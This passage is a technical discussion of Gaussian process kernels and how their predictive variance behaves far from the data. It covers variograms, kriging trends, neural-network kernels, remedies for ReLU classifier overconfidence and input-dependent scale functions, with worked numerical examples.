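A user who does not know whether the variance levels off may want a family of models that includes both possibilities. Schlather (2018), in *A parametric variogram model bridging between stationary and intrinsically stationary processes*, proposes the variogram

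v(d) = ((1 + d^α)^(β/α) − 1) / (2^(β/α) − 1), with 0 < α ≤ 2 and β ≤ 2,

which a user would multiply by a scale and combine with a length scale. Near zero it behaves like d^α, so α sets the smoothness of the function. At large distances β decides what happens. The variogram is bounded for β < 0, grows logarithmically for β = 0 and grows as d^β for β > 0. Setting α = β gives fractional Brownian motion.

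With α = 1, the variogram equals 1 at d = 1 for every β. At d = 50 it is 1.96 for β = −1, 5.7 for β = 0 and 50 for β = 1. Increasing β from −1 to 1 thus changes the model continuously from one whose variogram levels off to a random walk.

Schlather proves that the formula is a valid variogram for any number of inputs, but does not test its predictions. Schlather also cites a result that a bounded variogram can approximate an unbounded one as closely as desired on any bounded region. Data from such a region may therefore provide little evidence about whether β is slightly negative or slightly positive, even though its sign determines the error bars far from the data.

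The intrinsic Whittle–Matérn fields of Bolin and colleagues have a similar aim. An ordinary Matérn process is the solution of a differential equation driven by white noise, and Bolin and colleagues add a second operator to that equation:

(−Δ)^(β/2) (κ² − Δ)^(α/2) (τf) = white noise.

Here Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of second derivatives over the inputs, and τ sets the overall scale. The equation gives the Matérn family when β = 0 and fractional Brownian motion when α = 0. For one input, the variogram is bounded if β < 1/2, grows as log d if β = 1/2, and grows as d^(2β−1) if β lies between 1/2 and 3/2. The sum α + β sets the smoothness, and 1/κ is the distance at which short-range behaviour changes to long-range behaviour.

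Smoothness and variance growth can therefore be chosen separately. The variance of Brownian motion grows slowly, but its paths are rough. Integrating it makes the paths smooth, but the variance then grows as the cube of distance. With one input and α = β = 1, the model is smooth and its variance eventually grows in proportion to distance.

In this case, the slope of the function is a damped random walk with length scale L = 1/κ. The forecast starts along the last slope and gradually flattens. If s² is the variance of the slope and both value and slope are known at the last point, the variance at distance d = tL is

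V = s²L² (2t − 3 + 4e^(−t) − e^(−2t)).

This variance grows as d³ when d is much smaller than L, and in proportion to d when d is much larger. With L = 2 and the scale set so that V = 0.2 at d = 1, the variance is 24 at d = 10 and 161 at d = 50, compared with 200 and 25,000 for integrated Brownian motion.

Bolin and colleagues tested five versions of the model on kidney measurements from 300 patients in Salford, England, who were at high risk of kidney failure. The data had 15,887 readings over up to 6.64 years. They split each patient's record into ten intervals with about the same number of readings, fitted the model to the first k intervals and all the other patients' data, and predicted interval k + 1.

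The table below shows two of the several scores they used to evaluate the predictions. The log score is the negative logarithm of the forecast's probability density at the actual reading. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the whole forecast distribution lies from the reading. Lower is better for both.

| α | β | Variance far from the data | Log score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
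| 1 | 1 | grows linearly | −1.225 | 0.162 |
| 2 | 0 | levels off | −1.152 | 0.172 |
| 0 | 1.5 | grows faster than linearly | −1.136 | 0.162 |
| 1.5 | 0 | levels off | −1.111 | 0.167 |
| 0 | 2 | grows fastest | −0.952 | 0.179 |

The model with linear growth had the best log score and tied for the best CRPS. The worst model had β = 2, which Bolin and colleagues describe as essentially the integrated random walk used in earlier studies of these data. Its log score was 0.27 higher than the best, so on average it gave the actual readings about three quarters of the density that the best model did. In the forecasts they plot, the stationary models had narrower error bars but were often strongly biased.

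This supports linear growth over both a plateau and very fast growth for this kind of data. But the forecasts reached only about a tenth of a patient's readings ahead, where the models are still similar, and the first four models differ little in CRPS. Neither score measures coverage directly.

### Estimating the scale

For Brownian motion with exact readings, maximum likelihood gives a simple estimate of q:

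q̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − yᵢ₋₁)² / (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁), with y₀ = 0 at x₀ = 0.

Each term is the squared error in predicting a reading from the previous one, divided by the variance of that prediction when q = 1. If the starting level is unknown, the first term drops out and the divisor becomes n − 1.

When the function is Brownian motion, the standard error of q̂ is about √(2/n) times q, so fifty readings determine q to within about 20% and the width of the error bar to within about 10%.

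An alternative, leave-one-out cross-validation, uses the same formula but predicts each reading from its neighbours on both sides. For readings at equal spacing h, each interior term is the squared second difference, (yᵢ₊₁ − 2yᵢ + yᵢ₋₁)², divided by 2h.

Naslidnyk and colleagues compared maximum likelihood and cross-validation for noise-free readings that fill an interval ever more densely, when the true function may be rougher or smoother than Brownian motion. On their smoothness scale, Brownian motion is at 1/2 and integrated Brownian motion is at 3/2. The maximum-likelihood estimate can adjust to functions with a smoothness of up to 1, and the cross-validation estimate can adjust up to 3/2. They also proposed interior cross-validation, which extends the range further by leaving the end points out of the average.

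In one example, the true function was an integrated Brownian motion. Maximum likelihood gave q̂ = 0.067 and cross-validation gave 0.019. The cross-validation band looked well calibrated between the readings, and the maximum-likelihood band was unnecessarily wide.

The advantage can reverse outside the readings. Beyond the last reading, the cross-validation band in that example is about half as wide as the maximum-likelihood one, and the function can leave both by continuing along its slope. For the straight line f(x) = x, read exactly at n equally spaced points from 1/n to 1, maximum likelihood gives q̂ = 1/n and cross-validation gives 1/n². With n = 100, both forecast a value of 1 at x = 10, where the true value is 10. The standard deviation there is 0.3 with maximum likelihood and 0.03 with cross-validation, so the errors are 30 and 300 standard deviations. Interior cross-validation would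 give q̂ = 0 and therefore no error bar.

A kernel whose variance grows away from the data can therefore still be overconfident if the growth has the wrong form. The model estimates q from changes between neighbouring readings, then uses the assumed exponent to extrapolate the variance to the forecast distance. Suppose the true function is fractional Brownian motion with H = 0.75 and scale 1, with a hundred readings at a spacing of 0.01. The Brownian estimate of q is about 0.01^1.5/0.01 = 0.1. One unit past the data, the predicted variance is 0.1 but the true variance of the change is 1, so the 95% interval covers only about 46% of outcomes. With H = 0.25, the estimate of q is about 10, and the interval at the same distance is about three times too wide.

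Noise also inflates the differences between neighbouring readings. With q = 0.2, a spacing of 1 and a noise variance σ² of 1, the average squared difference is q + 2σ² = 2.2, so a user who ignored the noise would overestimate q by a factor of eleven. The usual check is the empirical variogram, which groups pairs of readings by their separation and averages the squared differences in each group. Here the averages would scatter around a line that starts at 2σ² = 2 and rises by 0.2 per unit of distance, so the intercept estimates 2σ² and the slope estimates q. According to Mohammadi, geostatisticians commonly fit a curve to these averages by least squares. At separations close to the length of the record, however, the pairs overlap so much that they amount to only one or two independent differences.

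Maximum likelihood can estimate the noise and q together, but the ordinary marginal likelihood breaks down for an intrinsic model because the prior has infinite variance in the direction of a constant shift. Bolin and colleagues avoid this problem by using a density that depends only on the differences between the function's values.

When there are too few data to determine q, the prior on it matters. A value for q is hard to judge directly, and its meaning changes with the number of integrations. Zhang and colleagues suggest putting the prior on something easier to picture, the standard deviation of the function at a chosen distance ahead, given its value and derivatives at the current point. If someone who knows the road thinks the temperature 50 km ahead has a standard deviation of about 3 degrees, this implies q = 0.18 degrees² per km for Brownian motion and q = 0.000216 degrees² per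 km³ for integrated Brownian motion. The two priors agree only at 50 km, and by 200 km the standard deviation is 6 degrees under Brownian motion and 24 under integrated Brownian motion. If records of earlier, similar functions exist, the user can estimate the growth from them instead, as a later section describes.

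## Trends, linear kernels and neural-network kernels

Error bars can also widen because the data leave a slope uncertain. If the slope is known only to within 0.1 degrees per kilometre, the forecast is uncertain by 10 degrees at a hundred kilometres and by 20 degrees at two hundred. The standard deviation grows in proportion to distance, so the variance grows as the square of distance, which is faster than under Brownian motion and slower than under integrated Brownian motion.

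### A line through eleven readings

Suppose the unknown function is a straight line, and a user measures it at x = 0, 1, …, 10 with independent noise of variance 1. The variance of the fitted line at x is

1/11 + (x − 5)²/110.

The first term is the variance of the line's height at the centre of the data, where eleven noise terms average out. In the second term, 110 is the sum of the squared distances of the inputs from their centre, and 1/110 is the variance of the slope. The total grows without levelling off, from 2.1 at x = 20 to 18.5 at x = 50, which gives 95% intervals of ±2.9 and ±8.4.

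### Universal kriging

Few functions are exactly straight, so geostatisticians combine a line with a stationary kernel. The model is f(x) = β₀ + β₁x + g(x), where β₀ and β₁ are unknown and g is a GP with mean zero and a stationary kernel. *Explaining and Connecting Kriging with Gaussian Process Regression* (2024) defines the general method, universal kriging, in which the mean is a sum of known functions with unknown coefficients. If the mean is only an unknown constant, the method is called ordinary kriging. *The Gaussian process modelling module in UQLab* (2017) lists constant, linear and quadratic trends as common choices.

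The prediction is a weighted sum Σᵢ λᵢyᵢ of the readings. *Accelerated kriging interpolation for real-time grid frequency forecasting* (2026) uses a linear trend and requires this sum to be unbiased whatever the trend's coefficients are. With one input, this means Σᵢ λᵢ = 1 and Σᵢ λᵢxᵢ = x. For example, to predict at x = 50 from readings at 0 and 10, the weights must be −4 and 5. Independent noise in the two readings then adds 16 + 25 = 41 times its variance to the forecast.

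For the general formula, let h(x) be the column (1, x)ᵀ and let H be the matrix whose i-th row is (1, xᵢ). The predictive variance is

V(x) + r(x)ᵀA⁻¹r(x), where A = Hᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹H and r(x) = h(x) − Hᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹k_n(x).

V(x) is the prediction variance when the coefficients are known. A⁻¹ is the covariance matrix of the estimated coefficients, and r(x) measures how much an error in each coefficient shifts the prediction. The two variances add because the prediction error with known coefficients is independent of the readings, and the estimated coefficients depend only on the readings.

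At a noise-free observation, r(x) is zero. Far from the data, k_n(x) goes to zero and r(x) approaches (1, x)ᵀ, so the predictive variance includes the slope's variance multiplied by x².

In the road example, suppose an error-free thermometer takes a reading at every kilometre from 0 to 50, and g has a Matérn-1/2 kernel with σ_f = 3 degrees and ℓ = 10 km.

| 95% half-width, in degrees | Kilometre 60 | Kilometre 80 | Kilometre 200 |
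|---|---|---|---|
| Known mean | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Unknown constant | 5.8 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Unknown intercept and slope | 7.1 | 10.7 | 28.3 |

An unknown constant raises the plateau slightly but does not remove it. Only the unknown slope makes the error bars grow without limit.

In this example the slope has a standard deviation of 0.08 degrees per kilometre, and a reading every metre would barely reduce it, because the function g can itself drift up or down over 50 kilometres and look like part of the trend. *On Prediction Properties of Kriging* (2017) proves that the estimated coefficients are inconsistent for this reason, meaning they need not converge to the true ones as readings fill a region. It recommends using such models for prediction rather than for identifying parameters.

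This helps with extrapolation because dense data cannot make the slope look certain. But how uncertain the slope remains depends on the kernel. Multiplying both σ_f² and ℓ by ten leaves the ratio σ_f²/ℓ unchanged, and the two models are hard to distinguish from dense readings, yet the slope's standard deviation doubles to 0.17. If a short record leads to too low an estimate of the plateau, the range of slopes will therefore also be too narrow.

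Turning the variance into a 95% interval requires Gaussian data, but the variance formula itself does not. *Accelerated kriging interpolation* notes that the predictor does not require Gaussian data either.

### When the trend bends

Universal kriging with a linear trend allows any slope but assumes that the slope never changes permanently. The term g can move the curve away from the trend line, but only by amounts comparable to σ_f.

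Suppose the true function behind the eleven readings is a line plus c(x − 5)². The readings determine c with a standard error of 1/√858 ≈ 0.034, so a function with c = 0.034 would usually look like a straight line in these data. The fitted line would then miss the function by 7.3 at x = 20 and by 69 at x = 50, which are 5 and 16 times its predicted standard deviation at those points.

More readings between 0 and 10 make this worse if the user keeps the straight-line model. With 101 readings instead of 11, the line's variance at x = 50 falls from 18.5 to 2.4. The extra readings also make a bend easier to detect, but a user who doesn't test for one gets a narrower interval around the same wrong line.

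Adding a quadratic term to the trend raises the variance at x = 20 from 2.1 to 56, and at x = 50 from 18.5 to about 4,750, an interval of ±135. The variance of a polynomial trend of degree p grows as the distance to the power 2p, but it doesn't account for possible higher-degree terms. With ten input variables, a full quadratic trend has 66 coefficients, so it needs at least 66 readings. Integrated Brownian motion doesn't require choosing a degree, because it lets the slope change at random everywhere, including beyond the last reading.

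### Distance from the data and distance from the origin

A user can also include a linear trend in the kernel. Rasmussen and Williams derive the linear kernel k(x, x') = σ₀² + x·x' from a linear function whose slopes have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1 and whose intercept has prior variance σ₀². The sum of two kernels is also a kernel, so a user can add the linear kernel to a Matérn kernel. (A later section reports how such sums perform in fits of scaling laws.) As the prior variances of the intercept and slopes go to infinity, the predictions become those of universal kriging. The formula with A is safer for computing that limit, because very large prior variances make K + σ²I hard to invert accurately.

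The prior variance of the linear kernel is σ₀² + |x|², so it grows with distance from the origin, wherever the data are. To see the consequences, move the eleven noisy readings to x = 100, 101, …, 110 and leave out the intercept. With k = xx', the predictive variance is

V(x) = x² / (1 + Σᵢ xᵢ²) = x²/121,386.

The variance V is exactly zero at x = 0, even though the nearest reading is a hundred units away, and it is only 0.33 at x = 200. The kernel forces every line through the origin, which has the same effect as an exact reading of zero at x = 0, as with Brownian motion. If the true function is x − 55, the model forecasts 95 at x = 200, where the true value is 145. The error is about 87 standard deviations.

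An intercept repairs this, provided that its prior variance is large enough for the scale of the inputs.

| Kernel | V at x = 0 | V at x = 105 | V at x = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| xx' | 0 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 + xx' | 0.99 | 0.09 | 1.14 |
| 10,000 + xx' | 98 | 0.09 | 81 |
| (x − 105)(x' − 105) | 99 | 0 | 81 |

An intercept with prior variance 1 barely helps. A line with a slope of around 1 that passes near the data can easily have an intercept of ±50 or ±100, which this prior makes extremely unlikely. At x = 200, the resulting interval is more than eight times too narrow.

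Centring the inputs on the data, as in the last row, solves the problem without a huge prior variance, because distance from the origin then equals distance from the centre of the data. But it moves the false certainty to x = 105, so the user should also subtract the mean of the measured values and add a modest intercept.

Even with an intercept, the linear kernel has another weakness for extrapolation. The model has only finitely many unknown coefficients, so enough exact readings remove all the uncertainty. With one input, two exact readings determine the line, and V is zero at every x. Rasmussen and Williams call such kernels "degenerate". Adding a Matérn kernel keeps V above zero away from the readings.

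The polynomial kernel (σ₀² + x·x')^p, where p is a positive integer, has the same weakness, and its prior variance grows much faster. With p = 3 and σ₀² = 1, the variance is 8 at |x| = 1 and about a million at |x| = 10. For this reason, Rasmussen and Williams consider the kernel "a rather strange choice" for regression. It has worked well in classification when the inputs lie between −1 and 1.

### Kernels of wide neural networks

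Neural networks lead to kernels that also depend on the origin. In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit applies a fixed activation function to a weighted sum of the inputs, and the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that if all the weights are independent and random, the function the network computes becomes a GP as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. The GP's kernel is the average, over the random weights, of the product of a hidden unit's values at the two inputs.

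Whether the uncertainty grows depends on the activation function. For the error function, an S-shaped curve that levels off on both sides, Rasmussen and Williams give a kernel built from an arcsine. Its prior variance never exceeds 1, so its error bars level off even though the kernel is not stationary. With both weight variances equal to 1 and a single exact reading at x = 5, V approaches 0.18 far away in either direction, well below the prior variance. The reading stays informative at any distance because functions drawn from this GP approach a constant on each side.

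The most common activation in modern networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which does not level off. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, derive its kernel, the arc-cosine kernel of order one:

k(x, x') = (1/π) |x| |x'| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. At x = x' the angle is zero, so the prior variance is |x|². For order n, where the activation is max(0, z) raised to the power n, the prior variance is proportional to |x|^(2n), and for a step function (order zero) it is constant. Stacking further ReLU layers does not change the growth, because each layer preserves the variance.

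With one input, the angle is either 0 or π, so the kernel is xx' when x and x' have the same sign and zero otherwise. Functions drawn from the GP are two straight lines that meet at the origin, with independent slopes. The eleven readings at 100 to 110 therefore give a variance of 0.33 at x = 200, the same as with the linear kernel. They give no information about the function at x = −200, where V is 40,000.

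Networks usually include a bias, which acts as an extra input fixed at 1. The kinks of the ReLU units then lie at random positions on the line, so functions from the GP can bend, but most of the kinks are near the origin. If the bias and the input weight have the same variance, the variance that the slope gains per unit of distance is 4/(π(1 + x²)²), which is 1.3 at x = 0 and about 10⁻⁸ at x = 100. The function is therefore almost perfectly straight from the readings at 100 to 110 out to x = 200, and V at x = 200 is 1.14, the same as with the kernel 1 + xx', even though the network has infinitely many hidden units.

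### Why a Bayesian ReLU classifier can stay confident

Classification raises a similar problem. A two-class network has an output f(x), which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts into the probability of one class. The network's confidence is the probability it gives to the more probable class.

A ReLU network is piecewise linear with finitely many pieces. Multiplying an input by a growing factor δ moves it away from the origin and eventually into a last piece, where the network's output f grows linearly with δ. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that the network's confidence therefore approaches 100% as δ grows, for almost every input.

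Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analyse what happens when the weights have a Gaussian distribution instead of single values. The output at x then has a mean m and a variance v, and the probability is approximately the logistic function of

z = m / √(1 + πv/8).

Far from the data, m grows in proportion to δ. Since v comes from uncertain slopes, it grows as δ², as in the line fit. The numerator and denominator of z then grow at the same rate, so z tends to a constant and the confidence to a value below 100%.

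The table gives a made-up example with m = 4δ. The middle column uses v = 4δ², and the last column adds a variance of 0.1δ³.

| δ | Fixed weights | Gaussian weights | Gaussian weights plus cubic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.2% | 92.4% | 92.2% |
| 10 | 100% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| 100 | 100% | 96.1% | 84.6% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 96.1% | 55.0% |

With Gaussian weights, the confidence levels off below 100% but is higher far from the data than near it. If the variance grows faster than δ², the confidence approaches 50%, but slowly, because z shrinks only as 1/√δ.

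Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a Gaussian distribution over only the last layer's weights is enough to keep the limiting confidence below 100%. If μ is the mean of those weights and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix, the limiting z is at most |μ|/√(πλ/8). A wider distribution lowers this limit, but it also lowers the confidence near the data. They choose the width of the prior by rewarding correct predictions on real images and low confidence on random noise.

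Their experiments use two small, older image classifiers, LeNet and ResNet-18. They fit the Gaussian with a Laplace approximation, which centres it on the trained weights and takes its covariance from the curvature of the training objective. In each task below, the network separates two easily confused classes, and the far-away inputs are images of uniform noise multiplied by 100. The table shows the average confidence, which should be 50% on the noise.

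| Source of the two classes | Test images, fixed weights | Test images, Gaussian last layer | Noise, fixed weights | Noise, Gaussian last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.9% | 79.4% | 100.0% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 96.3% | 76.4% | 98.9% | 50.6% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.4% | 80.7% | 98.8% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 94.5% | 66.7% | 100.0% | 53.5% |

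The Gaussian last layer greatly reduces confidence on the noise, but it also lowers confidence on genuine test images by about 20 to 30 percentage points. The results with all ten classes are less consistent. On noise multiplied by 2,000, where the ideal confidence is 10%, the Gaussian last layer gives 17.4% for CIFAR-10 but 99.9% for MNIST. A Gaussian over all the layers, with a different approximation to the covariance, gives 61.8% for CIFAR-10 and 55.6% for MNIST. Kristiadi and colleagues prove a limit below 100% only for two classes, so their theorem does not cover these results.

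### Spreading the kinks evenly

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, add the missing variance. They place ReLU functions max(0, x − c) at evenly spaced kinks c along the positive half-line and give their coefficients independent Gaussian priors, with variances proportional to the spacing. As the spacing shrinks to zero, the sum becomes a GP with variance

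s² ∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = s²x³/3,

where s² sets the scale. This is the spline prior of the previous section, and the even spacing of the kinks makes the difference from the arc-cosine kernel. A mirror-image set of functions covers negative x, which gives the double-sided cubic spline kernel. For several inputs, they average the kernel over the inputs.

The kernel is zero at the origin and tiny near it. Kristiadi and colleagues centre and scale the data to lie near the origin, then add the GP to an already trained network. The GP is nearly zero at the data, so the data provide almost no information about it and no conditioning is needed. The prediction keeps its mean, and its variance becomes v(x) + k(x, x). They prove that the variance grows as δ³ and that, with C classes, the confidence in each tends to 1/C. In practice they also apply the kernel to the network's hidden layers, because an unusual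 image may be close to the training images in pixel space but far from them in a hidden layer.

One experiment tested the method on noise images multiplied by 2,000. With CIFAR-10, the kernel cut the average confidence of three Bayesian networks from 64.5%, 63.5% and 46.4% to 29.9%, 29.3% and 22.0%. With SVHN, it cut two of the three to 27.5%. These values are still well above the ideal of 10%, but much of the gap probably arises because each prediction averaged only ten random samples. If each sample puts all its weight on one of ten classes at random, the class chosen most often gets 27.5% on average.

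The kernel also helped with more realistic outliers, such as images from another data set. Kristiadi and colleagues measured the share of outliers that a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of genuine images. Adding the kernel to a Gaussian last layer lowered this share from 24.8% to 3.6% for MNIST and from 29.8% to 24.2% for CIFAR-10. These reductions required tuning the kernel's scale on noise images, which damaged calibration near the data. On CIFAR-10, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 2.8 to 12.5 percentage points. Tuning on genuine images alone kept the gap at 3.6 points but lowered the share only to 29.6%.

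Their regression experiments bear most directly on plateaus. They standardised four data sets and computed error bars at random inputs multiplied by 2,000. A sparse GP, which summarises the data by 50 representative points, had average standard deviations there of between 1.0 and 3.1 across the data sets. Adding the cubic kernel raised them to between 1,931 and 1,974. The four values nearly agree because they depend almost entirely on the distance and a preset scale of 0.001. No true values exist at these inputs, so the experiment cannot show whether the error bars grow at the right rate.

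### Later remedies for classifiers

Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2023), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, argue that Gaussian weights do not guarantee the right confidence far from the data, and that outliers near the data are an "afterthought" in the cubic-kernel approach. Their alternative needs no distribution over weights and instead adds an extra class that stands for "none of the above". The score of this class is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the last hidden layer's values, while the other classes' scores are linear in those values. The squares dominate far from the data, and Rashid and colleagues prove that a ReLU network then assigns almost every input to the extra class. They train this class on a separate set of outlier images so that it also recognises outliers close to the data.

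Rashid and colleagues also observe that the original problem does not arise in networks with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a fixed size. The scores then stay bounded, so the confidence cannot get arbitrarily close to 100%. It can still be very high, for example 99.9%.

### Why a plateau suits classification better than regression

In *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning*, Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020) take the opposite approach and design activations that make a wide network behave like a GP with a Matérn kernel. For ν = 3/2, the activation is a ReLU multiplied by a decaying exponential, proportional to z·exp(−√3z/ℓ) for positive z and zero otherwise. Their claim that GPs with stationary kernels "do not overconfidently extrapolate far from the training data" seems to contradict the earlier sections.

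The variance plateau of a stationary GP can do harm in regression but not in two-class classification. In both, the mean returns to zero far from the data. In a two-class problem, z = 0 gives a confidence of 50% whatever the variance is, so the model is already as uncertain as it can be. In regression, a mean of zero is a specific forecast, and the plateau determines how far from it the model expects the true value to lie.

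Their networks would do worse in regression than an ordinary Matérn kernel. Because the random biases have a finite variance σ_b², the kinks are again concentrated around the origin, and the kernel is a Matérn kernel multiplied by exp(−x²/2σ_m²) and exp(−x'²/2σ_m²), where σ_m² = 2σ_b² + ℓ². With σ_b = 5 and ℓ = 1, the prior variance at x = 20 is 0.0004 of its value at the origin. At that point, a classifier would correctly predict a probability of 50%, but a regression model would predict the prior mean with an error bar 2% as wide as at the origin.

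## Multiplying a kernel by an input-dependent scale

The networks with Matérn-like activations have error bars that shrink far from the origin, because their kernel contains a factor that shrinks there. A factor that grows makes the error bars widen instead. A user can take any stationary kernel k₀ and any function g and form

k(x, x') = g(x) g(x') k₀(x, x').

If h is a GP with a stationary kernel k₀, then f(x) = g(x)h(x) has kernel g(x)g(x′)k₀(x, x′), so g scales a stationary function by an amount that depends on the input. Noack and Sethian (2022) prove in *Advanced Stationary and Non-Stationary Kernel Designs for Domain-Aware Gaussian Processes* that this kernel is valid for any g. This holds because g only changes each weight aᵢ in the positive-definiteness condition to aᵢg(xᵢ), and k₀ satisfies the condition for all weights.

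### From the scale to the error bar

An exact reading yᵢ of f is also an exact reading yᵢ/g(xᵢ) of h, provided g(xᵢ) is not zero. The user can therefore condition h on the rescaled readings and multiply the result by g(x):

μ(x) = g(x) μ_h(x) and V(x) = g(x)² V_h(x).

The same holds for noisy readings, except that the noise variance for h becomes σ²/g(xᵢ)², which varies between readings. Far from the data, V_h rises to σ_f², so V(x) approaches g(x)²σ_f². The choice of g therefore determines how fast the error bars grow.

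Suppose an error-free thermometer takes a reading at every kilometre of the road from 0 to 50, and h has a Matérn-1/2 kernel with σ_f = 3 degrees and ℓ = 10 km. The table compares three scales that equal 1 up to kilometre 50 and differ beyond it.

| g(x) past kilometre 50 | 95% half-width at kilometre 60 | at 80 | at 200 | at 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| √(x/50) | 6.0 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 37 |
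| x/50 | 6.6 | 9.4 | 23.5 | 235 |

The forecast still returns to the prior mean in all three cases, whereas Brownian motion keeps it at the last value. The resulting error matters less than it did when the variance plateaued, because the interval is now wide enough to allow for it. In the earlier random-walk example, where the last reading was 2, a scale that gives the correct variance of 20 at d = 100 produces the interval 0 ± 8.77, which contains the true value 93% of the time.

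The two growing scales are an odd description of the road, though. They imply that temperatures vary more beyond kilometre 50, and the only reason for that assumption is that nobody has measured there. If someone later takes readings between kilometres 50 and 100, the user must either keep g and expect temperatures to vary more on that stretch, or move the bend to kilometre 100 and so change the prior after seeing where the data are. The random-walk and spline kernels avoid this problem because their uncertainty grows with distance from the last reading. A scale is a natural choice only if the function varies more at some inputs than at others.

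Brownian motion is itself a scaled stationary GP if we measure distance in u = log x. Take g(x) = √x and a Matérn-1/2 kernel in u with signal variance q and length scale 2. For positive inputs the product is

q √(xx') exp(−|u − u'|/2) = q min(x, x').

So an input-dependent scale can reproduce a design whose uncertainty grows without needing a bend at the edge of the data. It also reproduces that design's weakness: g is zero at x = 0, so the error bar has zero width there.

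If g passes through zero, the model fixes f at zero there, with no uncertainty. Noack and Sethian illustrate their theorem with k(x, x') = xx'k₀(x, x'), where k₀ is a Matérn kernel. In their example, the stationary kernel's error bars are too wide on the left, where the function varies little, and too narrow on the right. The scaled kernel corrects both, but it also fixes f(0) at zero. A linear scale a + bx only moves this false certainty to x = −a/b.

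The scaled kernel gives much larger variances far from the data than the plain linear kernel xx'. For the eleven readings at x = 100 to 110, the linear kernel gave a variance of 0.33 at x = 200. Multiplying it by a Matérn-1/2 kernel (σ_f = 1, ℓ = 10) raises the variance to 40,000, because h at 200 is practically independent of h at 110.

### Non-stationary kernels that still level off

Many non-stationary kernels leave the prior variance alone and vary the length scale instead. Noack and Sethian give the example of a map of the United States, where the height of the ground is correlated over miles in the Sierra Nevada and over hundreds of miles in the Great Plains. The Gibbs kernel handles this with a length scale ℓ(x) that depends on the input:

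k(x, x') = σ_f² √(2ℓ(x)ℓ(x') / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x')²)) exp(−(x − x')² / (ℓ(x)² + ℓ(x')²)).

When x = x', the square root and the exponential both equal one, so k(x, x) = σ_f² everywhere and V(x) cannot exceed σ_f².

The error bars do not keep widening for long, even if the length scale grows quickly outside the data. Fast enough growth keeps the exponential away from zero, but the square root then goes to zero. If the length scale at the reading is ℓ' and the query is a large distance D away, the correlation is largest when ℓ(x) = 2D, where it is about 0.78√(ℓ'/D). A single exact reading therefore leaves V at 94% of σ_f² or more at D = 10ℓ', and at 99.4% or more at D = 100ℓ', whatever the function ℓ(x).

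Paciorek and Schervish extended the idea to Matérn kernels and several inputs. Risser, Noack and colleagues (2024), in *Compactly-supported nonstationary kernels for computing exact Gaussian processes on big data*, give a version in which the scale varies as well. With d inputs and Σ(x) for the squared length scale at x, it is

k(x, x') = g(x) g(x') · [Σ(x)Σ(x')]^(d/4) / S^(d/2) · M_ν(|x − x'| / √S), where S = (Σ(x) + Σ(x'))/2

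and M_ν is the Matérn correlation with length scale 1. Setting Σ constant gives the scaled stationary kernel. Setting g constant gives the Paciorek–Schervish kernel, whose variance levels off like that of the Gibbs kernel. Only g can make the error bars grow without limit.

Noack and Sethian print the kernel without the numerator [Σ(x)Σ(x')]^(d/4). Kielstra and Lindsey (2025) also omit it in *Gaussian process regression with log-linear scaling for common non-stationary kernels*, leaving the user's scale function to absorb such factors. Without the numerator and with a constant scale, the prior variance for a one-dimensional input is proportional to 1/ℓ(x). A user who makes the length scale ten times longer in some region would also, perhaps unknowingly, cut the variance there to a tenth.

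Deep kernels also limit how large the error bar can get. They pass the inputs through a neural network φ and apply a stationary kernel to the distance between φ(x) and φ(x'). Noack, Luo and Risser (2024) explain in *A Unifying Perspective on Non-Stationary Kernels for Deeper Gaussian Processes* that this warps the input space but keeps the signal variance constant. If the network's output also levels off far from the data, φ(x) stays within a fixed distance of the mapped training points, and the error bar may never reach the limit.

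### Learning the scale from the data

The modeller must supply g and can fit it to the data, but the marginal likelihood depends on g only through its values at the training inputs. The three scales in the road example therefore have exactly the same likelihood, although their error bars at kilometre 2,000 differ by a factor of up to 40. Beyond the data, a fitted g follows the formula the modeller chose for it.

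Risser and colleagues keep g positive by modelling log g as a weighted sum of basis functions, such as polynomials or splines. Suppose the only basis function is x and the fitted scale doubles from kilometre 0 to kilometre 50, so that g(x) = 2^(x/50). The straight line g(x) = 1 + x/50 also doubles over that stretch and stays within about 6% of the exponential. At kilometre 200, however, the exponential is 16 and the line is 5, and at kilometre 500 they are 1,024 and 11. Now suppose the straight line is the true scale and h has a known Matérn-1/2 kernel. The log likelihood of a thousand exact readings between kilometres 0 and 50 is then only about 1.9 higher on average under the line than under the exponential. That makes the data about seven times as probable under the true scale, which is modest evidence for a choice that changes the error bar at kilometre 500 by a factor of 93.

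Noack and colleagues build g from bumps exp(−|x − x_k|²/w) with centres x_k and fitted weights. Each bump decays towards zero away from its centre, so g also decays away from the centres, and the error bars shrink instead of widening. If w = 0.1 and the last centre is at x = 1, that bump has fallen to about 0.00005 at x = 2. This form is flexible within the data, but the predictions have almost no uncertainty outside them, which is worse than error bars that level off.

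Risser and colleagues warn that a flexible g can overfit, and put a prior on the weights that shrinks them towards zero unless the data support larger values. This prior is sensible within the range of the data. Its effect on extrapolation depends on the basis, but if the weights are zero, g is constant and the predictive variance again levels off far from the data.

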